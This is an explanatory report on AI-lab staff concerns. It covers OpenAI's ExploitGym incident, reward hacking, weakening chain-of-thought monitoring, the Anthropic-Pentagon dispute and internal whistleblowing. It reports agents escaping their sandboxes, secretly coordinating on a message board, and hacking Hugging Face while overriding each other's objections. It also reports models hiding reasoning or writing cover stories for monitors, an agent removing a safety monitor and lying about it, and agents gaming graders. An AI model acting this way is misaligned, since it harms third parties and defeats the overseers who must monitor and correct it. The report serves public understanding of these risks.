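In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Many copies of these models, called agents, worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to contain a model's actions. In many experiments, OpenAI gave the agents no internet access and no way to contact one another, but they found ways to get both. On May 12, an agent left the first message for others on a shared internal service, and on May 26, an agent reached the internet.

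OpenAI had several chances to notice this activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), one OpenAI team saw some of it in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On July 4 the agents overloaded the shared service and it went down. The security team rebuilt it and removed the agents' access. The people leading that response didn't know about the message board, so they let testing resume, and by July 8 the agents had built another.

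The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it left out many of the safeguards its products have. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents rarely gave up on these tasks, which made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. Agents started looking for the answers elsewhere. They broke into an application on Modal, a cloud platform, and then into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers.

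At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to an Axios report on OpenAI's technical account. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. Meanwhile, agents broke further into OpenAI, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

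Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and went public on July 21. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it explained that the second was a research prototype it had never meant to release. A rule that gives the government access to models before release would therefore not have covered the model that did most of the damage.

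OpenAI switched off the prototype, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. It also tightened its network controls, which slowed research. OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate, and Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked the company. By late August OpenAI had paused some training and introduced a rule for the most serious alerts. Staff should now stop the activity that set off the alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

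The agents' written reasoning, parts of which OpenAI published, shows how they got past their objections. One agent noted that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and stopped. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Many already had the hidden answer but kept hacking for days because they had read online that the test also checked how a model had found the answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the extra hacking could not have improved their scores.

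OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking personally, argued that it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover (Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thought the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests the agents wanted more than test answers. But the incident shows that agents can escape, cooperate and steal credentials without any ambition to take over.

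Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Axios also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In October OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

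### What staff told Axios in November

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The article, published by Axios on November 24, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

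Axios did not name the sources or estimate how many employees agreed with them, so its "many" is hard to interpret. Still, two dozen people with knowledge of two rival companies are harder to dismiss than the single witnesses behind several of Gladstone's claims. Much of what they said also fits what OpenAI itself has published.

One of their technical worries is that training can teach a model to cheat. Reinforcement learning rewards good scores, and a model can sometimes get a good score without doing the task. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard programming problem. It solves the problem honestly 5 times and copies from the answer file 20 times. If the grader can't tell the difference, training will reinforce cheating four times as often as honest work.

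OpenAI found a real example of an agent being rewarded for cheating while investigating the Hugging Face incident. It had asked the agent to recreate a piece of software, and the agent broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. During one training run that contributed to the research prototype, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the rewards reinforced this behaviour. Developers can only penalise cheating they notice, and Christiano and Wiblin warn that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly.

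The sources also worried that a model's reasoning no longer shows what the model is doing. Many models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI rewards the results of this reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. Other AI systems can then read the chain of thought and alert staff. This monitoring can work very well. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" before going ahead.

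In September Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down. Axios's sources went further and said the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A cover story is worse than missing reasoning, because staff who notice that reasoning is missing at least know to look more closely.

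Insiders disagree about what to do. Some told Axios that the problems are fixable, and the Hugging Face investigation is good evidence for that view. OpenAI ran its current monitoring system on records of the incident and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a separate test, giving a model the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT made it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Better monitoring and ordinary safeguards, which OpenAI hadn't used in the original tests, might therefore have prevented the incident.

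Others want the companies to stop training new models altogether because of what could happen as models improve. One researcher told Axios that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, said there was still no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Marks also said that more senior employees were more worried (Fortune (2026)). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in support of Jacob Coxon's resignation that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

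These positions are closer than they sound. OpenAI's tests show that monitoring would have worked on a model whose reasoning was easy to read, while the people who want to stop worry mainly about later models whose reasoning may not be. Fixing the problem probably depends on companies being able to replace this kind of monitoring before it fails.

Some staff think the companies could keep their strongest models internal and sell only limited access, for example through products for science or mathematics. Researchers warn that testing and using the models internally is also risky, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. Anthropic similarly told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.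 In the replies Axios reported, neither company disputed that the strongest internal models were hard to control.

### When AI does the research

Automated AI research could make both dangers arrive sooner, for reasons Pachocki gives in his September essay. For years, developers have improved their models mainly by training them with more computing power, while people designed the methods and ran the experiments. Once models can do this research themselves, a company can also use computing power to add researchers, and recursive self-improvement is under way.

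If automation speeds up AI development, some safety work may not speed up as easily. Suppose a company needs six months to understand how a new model behaves. If a new generation arrives every year, the company has time to finish. If automation cuts the gap to four months, the company will start relying on each new model before it understands the previous one. A misaligned model might also pass on its faults by helping to train the next. Pachocki says the hard part of automating research is keeping people involved, and he fears that nobody is prepared for the consequences if machine intelligence keeps rising rapidly.

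Pachocki nonetheless wants OpenAI to build an automated researcher. He argues in the essay that this is the only way to stay at the frontier, and that progress in alignment has usually come with general progress in AI. He also says that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He therefore proposes using automated research to improve safety while slowing down when necessary. The plan is coherent, but OpenAI would have to decide when it is going too fast using monitoring tools that Pachocki, its chief scientist, thinks are getting weaker.

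OpenAI's agents already do a good deal of research work. In August 2026, experiments per researcher reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. But people still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed human help (Fortune (2026)).

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Research doesn't necessarily go five times as fast as a result, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for chips and interpret results. Anthropic gave a more telling sign in the filing for its share offering, where it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI, as quoted in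 Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193*. In April it had judged that Mythos Preview did not meet that definition.

Anthropic is also finding its models harder to measure. In an August report, it described "Model 2", an unreleased system that staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The company was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. In the same August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

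In November, Pachocki proposed a common way to measure progress (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. The average loss over a long text is the model's log-perplexity, so a lower score means better predictions.

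| Model or stage | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| A model that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 |

The Vanguard USA took these figures from the essay. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct token rose from about 37 per cent at 0.99 to about 47 per cent at 0.76. Part of Pachocki's point is that small gains in prediction like this one can bring large and unexpected gains in ability.

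Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity score that none of them will go beyond until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, AI could help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and these might outpace advances in safety. A perplexity limit would apply no matter how much of the research AI had done.

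The perplexity score has serious weaknesses, and Pachocki acknowledges several. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Microsoft's AI chief made the same point, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The score also misses improvements made after pre-training. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Pachocki suggests combining the score with other measurements, but names no first limit or date.

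### The cryptography findings

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The research poses a misuse risk because anyone who learned of the weaknesses the companies had found might be able to read protected information. The public warnings about it came from the government and the companies, not from employees speaking for themselves.

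Anthropic and OpenAI explained some of what had happened in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. They now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their original schedule.

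The statement announced no pause. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They also haven't named the affected algorithms. Outsiders therefore can't judge for themselves how serious the weaknesses are, and the government's notices were hard to reconcile. On December 2, the NSA warned of a significant threat and also issued a milder statement with two other agencies. Both could be true if an attack is possible but would take time or unusual resources.

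A pause would limit how many people know about the weaknesses and how many more the companies find. But it would not remove existing weaknesses, and the companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom they cite, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research. These are good arguments for continuing the research, but weaker ones for letting many people see the results before the vulnerable systems are replaced.

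### The case for giving defenders strong models

Many security experts make a similar argument about the models themselves. After the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's most advanced models, Stamos and more than 40 others, including the head of the security company Sophos and the computer scientist Paul Vixie, signed a letter asking it to reverse the decision. According to Axios, they argued that the restrictions had taken the best tools from defenders when no real risk justified doing so. Other models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could do what had alarmed the government about Fable 5. A proof of concept also helps a security team understand what it has to repair.

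The Hugging Face incident partly supports them, because the company used AI to investigate the attack, running a Chinese model on its own computers (TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library*, 2026). Delangue concluded that every defender should have broad access to AI. Defenders have also used frontier models to find critical flaws in the internet's core infrastructure, which led to an urgent series of disclosures in October 2026 that some called "Black October" (OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*).

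This argument is strongest when attackers already have a similar tool. Withholding Fable 5 would do little to stop someone who can download a comparable model, but it would hinder a hospital's security team. The argument is weaker for a model that can do something no other model can. Defenders may need weeks to test and install a patch, and during that time an attacker needs to find only one unpatched system. Anthropic's earlier practice of giving Mythos only to vetted defenders was a sensible compromise, and the letter's supporters had reason to object when the government ended even that.

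Pachocki calls the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models, but warns against using that need as an excuse for recklessness. The argument also depends on the models serving whoever uses them. If they don't, giving them to more defenders puts potential intruders inside more networks.

### Doubts about the danger

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called such fears a distraction. He also said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, and that companies would face enormous liability for any damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a weaker one when a catastrophe would cost more than they could pay. Nvidia also earns money by selling chips to the companies Huang is defending.

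The details of the July incident give sceptics a better argument. OpenAI gave its models a hacking test, left out many of its usual safeguards and included tasks that may have been impossible. The agents then did what the test encouraged, but in a place where they had no permission to do it. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how a model would behave in an ordinary office. Sceptics can also point to Anthropic's assessment in August. The company rated the risk as low and said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

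The incident is less alarming for ordinary customers because it happened under unusual conditions. That is less reassuring about AI companies, which have to create such conditions whenever they test how dangerous a new model is. OpenAI had isolated its agents, and its staff saw warning signs weeks before the breach, but the agents still reached another company's servers.

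## Why do some employees object to military and government uses?

Employees who object to military and government uses worry about harm from models that work as intended for a customer who breaks no law. Most of their public objections concern mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without a human decision. The dispute over these uses reached a crisis in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to allow either one. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, then tried to force the company to allow them.

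### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was already a defence supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

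In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

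Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained the refusal on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where the law allows it. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, mainly because he considered current models too unreliable, but he thought such weapons might eventually be critical to national defence. Better technology could therefore address much of his objection to the weapons, but it would make the surveillance problem worse.

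### The ultimatum and the blacklist

Amodei had met Hegseth two days earlier. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off. Or the department might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because they implied both that Anthropic was a danger and that Claude was essential.

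At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, his post would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

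The formal letter that Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower, covering only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The department's entire rationale was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote after the two posts. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained of the company's hostility in the press. But on the morning of March 4 he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to see why he would have done this if he believed that Anthropic might sabotage the armed forces.

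### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement to put models on classified networks on February 27, the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle the dispute with Anthropic. It also opposed the supply chain label. But its contract permitted "all lawful purposes", essentially the term Anthropic had refused.

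The agreement drew criticism at once. In a memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and public statements by its chief executive, Sam Altman, "straight up lies", according to Fortune (2026). After the memo leaked, Amodei apologised for its tone. On March 2 OpenAI published stricter terms on surveillance and said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) remained doubtful, arguing that OpenAI's muddled messages that week had only raised more questions about what it would do for the government.

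| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's terms after March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Technical checks | None that Anthropic can operate after delivery | OpenAI runs its own safety software in the cloud |
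| Company staff | No direct view of how the Pentagon uses Claude | Engineers and researchers with security clearances take part |

Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons was clearer than OpenAI's, but Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to follow it. OpenAI accepted a ban with more exceptions but kept more ability to notice violations. OpenAI's claim that its agreement has more guardrails is therefore plausible when applied to enforcement, but not to the wording on weapons.

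### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had based its designation on two laws. Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and ruled against the government on August 27. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic did not meet this definition, and that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

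The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one on September 25. The majority held that this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

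The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. Lin considered what appear to be the same incidents and gave them little weight. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

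The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the technology. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it has delivered it. The appeals court was concerned with refusals that Anthropic trains into a model before delivery. The Pentagon tests each model before using it and could catch many such refusals, but it cannot test every request that might come up in a war.

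For now, Anthropic can't supply the Pentagon, and contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work, but other agencies may still use it, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

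The government has meanwhile kept working with Anthropic. Lin cited news reports that the NSA, a Pentagon agency, began using the Mythos model in April.

### What staff did

Employees at competing companies supported Anthropic while it was still under the ultimatum. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The employees accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*.

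The letter had just over 200 signatures on the evening of February 26. Two days later it had 573 from Google employees and 93 from OpenAI employees, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Fortune counted nearly 900 by March 10, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put the later total at almost a thousand. The organisers checked that signers worked at the companies but let them stay anonymous. About half of the early signers gave their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

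The 573 Google signers made up about 0.3 per cent of the nearly 200,000 employees of its parent company, Alphabet, and the 93 OpenAI signers made up about one per cent of its staff. Many Alphabet employees have nothing to do with AI, and some people who agreed with the letter may have been afraid to sign, so the real level of support could be much higher. The letter shows that some employees at both companies objected, but not that most did.

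More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. They wanted Google to apply Anthropic's two limits to its own model, Gemini. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. On March 9, he and more than 30 other Google and OpenAI employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic (Zeff (2026), *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*).

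The employees signed the brief in a personal capacity and warned that punishing a leading AI company would damage American competitiveness. Someone could agree and still want the Pentagon to have unrestricted access to AI, so signing the brief doesn't necessarily mean objecting to military use. Google and OpenAI employees also filed a brief in the Washington case on March 13.

At least one employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware, resigned over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. She said the company had announced it before properly defining the limits. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). She also said that AI has an important role in national security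 and that she respected Altman. Some reports called her the head of robotics, but OpenAI said she was responsible only for the division's hardware and operations (The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026)).

### Google's second protest

In April 2026 more than 560 Google employees urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified military work entirely, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Other counts from around the same time were slightly higher, such as the more than 600 reported in AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signers included over 20 directors and vice presidents.

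Google's staff had won a similar fight in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped those prohibitions in February 2025. By April 2026 it had supplied Gemini to three million Pentagon personnel and was negotiating classified access under "all lawful uses" terms, according to The Next Web.

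Maven shows that employees can stop a contract and that a company can later withdraw the policy they won. The principles were Google's own, so it could change them without anyone's consent. The new letter may also have come too late, since Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* noted a media report that Google had already reached an agreement with the Pentagon.

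### Unreliable weapons

The simplest objection to autonomous weapons is that models make mistakes, and a mistake with a weapon can kill someone. Even a small error rate is dangerous when a system classifies many people. Suppose a system classifies 10,000 people, ten of whom are fighters, with 99 per cent accuracy for both fighters and civilians. It would flag about ten fighters and 100 civilians. A person who checked each result could catch many of the errors, but a fully autonomous weapon would fire without that check.

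The Pentagon said in February that it did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's ban on such weapons would have had little effect on the Pentagon at the time, and the dispute was mainly about who could decide to allow them later.

OpenAI's contract largely lets the government decide whether the company's AI can direct weapons independently. The contract prohibits this only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* says that only the Pentagon's own policy appears to regulate autonomous weapons specifically, and that the Pentagon can change this policy without asking Congress.

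OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the rules as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text supports this only in part, because it gives a date for the directive that requires testing of autonomous systems but no date in the sentence about human control. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that that sentence refers to whatever policy is then in force.

OpenAI also says its models cannot power autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud, not on the weapon. This would rule out using them in a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its signal. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone with a working connection, so OpenAI's limits on the Pentagon also depend on its safety software and on the staff who monitor the system.

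### Surveillance with purchased data

Amodei's main example of legal surveillance was the government buying detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which it can do without a warrant. One record may reveal little, but AI can combine many of them into a picture of a person's life, and do this for millions of people.

The labor required used to limit this kind of surveillance. Suppose an analyst needs one day to turn a person's purchased records into a profile. Profiling a million people would take 4,000 analysts a year, at 250 working days each. If a model could write a profile in a minute, 700 copies of it could finish the job in a day. Surveillance could become far more extensive without any change in the law.

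The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that it had no interest in doing it. That is reassuring only if the Pentagon and its critics mean the same thing by "mass surveillance", and an official could believe that buying commercial records is not surveillance.

OpenAI's terms of March 2 prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. They improve on the first version, which barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information. But the new terms cover only intentional surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, one of Anthropic's concerns was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Accidental collection like this might not break OpenAI's contract.

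### Concentrated power

Other employees fear what a government could do if it no longer needed many people to cooperate. The Google staff who wrote to Pichai warned that AI systems "can centralize power", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). In a January essay, Amodei had called for limits on AI within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

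A government that wants to spy on its opponents or use force against them has traditionally needed analysts, police and soldiers. Any of them can refuse an unlawful order, resign or tell a journalist. Replacing them with AI removes those chances to resist. A developer could train its model to refuse such orders, but under the Washington ruling, built-in refusals are a legitimate reason to exclude the supplier.

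A contract is a poor defence against this danger. OpenAI's agreement bars its system from making high-stakes decisions that existing rules require a person to approve, and OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it. These terms may stop an official who ignores government policy, but they offer less protection if the government changes the policy. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also shows that a company may not always be free to withdraw.

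Lin's ruling gives this fear some support, because she found that the government had tried to make an example of a company that criticised it. But the same case shows that a company can challenge the government in public and win in court. The evidence is better support for stronger legal limits on government use of AI than for a prediction of totalitarian rule.

### Work that staff cannot check

The April letter opposed all classified work because staff might never learn how Google's models were being used. It warned that Gemini could contribute to lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

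Anthropic's experience supports this argument. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or directly observe its use of Claude. One safeguard recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The Pentagon could have used Claude for a prohibited purpose for years without Anthropic finding out.

OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect, because its safety software runs alongside the model and some of its staff have security clearances. Most employees would still have to trust the cleared staff, who could not freely discuss what they saw. Refusing all classified work avoids the problem but rules out useful work, such as translating intercepted messages or repairing flaws in military networks. Independent inspectors with clearances would address the concern more directly, if they could report violations to someone outside the department.

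### The case for defence work

Many people who objected to these uses support defence work in general. Amodei wrote that partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine are vital to defending democracy, and that AI should help democracies defeat their autocratic adversaries. OpenAI argued that the American military "absolutely needs" strong models because potential adversaries are adopting AI. Employees who accept these arguments see a duty to give the country's defenders good tools. In their view, a model that detects an incoming attack sooner could save lives, and a company that refuses to supply it bears some responsibility for the result.

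Supporters of the government argue that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how the armed forces use technology. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Altman made a related point, saying it is "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

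Michael also gave a practical example of the Pentagon's concern, saying that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. A commander can hardly wait for a company to answer during an attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses of a tool that a mission depends on.

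Elected leaders have a far better claim than a company's executives to decide how a country fights. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a supplier whose terms it accepts, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. It is a weaker reason to compel Anthropic or bar its other customers from dealing with it. An "all lawful uses" clause also doesn't necessarily mean that elected legislators set the limits. Where Congress has passed no specific law, as with autonomous weapons, the Pentagon largely sets its own.

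A more pragmatic argument for staying involved is that someone else will do the work if the company refuses. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI signed within hours of the ban. After Google withdrew from Maven, other companies continued the programme. An employee might reasonably conclude that a cautious company does more good by taking the contract and insisting on safeguards.

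This argument is weaker if the companies refuse together, as "We Will Not Be Divided" asked them to. A company that refuses alone loses the contract, and the Pentagon gets the same use from a competitor. If every leading company refuses the same two uses, the Pentagon has to accept the limits or settle for a weaker model. OpenAI did not refuse, but it accepted the Pentagon's terms only with changes. It added its explicit ban on surveillance using purchased data only after Anthropic had refused to allow such surveillance and critics had attacked OpenAI's first version.

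## What happens when an employee raises a concern inside the company?

An employee with a concern usually tells someone inside the company before telling anyone outside it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI workers who want to speak up, reports in *AI Companies* that three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had first tried to raise the matter internally. AIWI expects the share at AI companies to be at least as high. The concern may go to a manager, a security or safety team, a hotline, an executive or the board, and it can stall with any of them.

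### From a manager to the board

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the most detailed public description of this route. OpenAI prefers staff to raise AI safety concerns in ordinary discussions about research and launches, because judging them takes a lot of context. At this stage a manager decides what to do and is supposed to escalate problems promptly, but the policy sets no deadline and doesn't mention a written record. A concern can therefore go no further if the manager disagrees with it or forgets about it.

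A manager will often pass a technical problem to a security or safety team, which decides how urgent it is. This usually leaves a record, such as a ticket or an alert, but the record doesn't guarantee a fix. According to Gladstone's source from OpenAI, a flaw that exposed model weights went unfixed for months after testers recorded it. The alarm before the Hugging Face breach didn't stop the test either.

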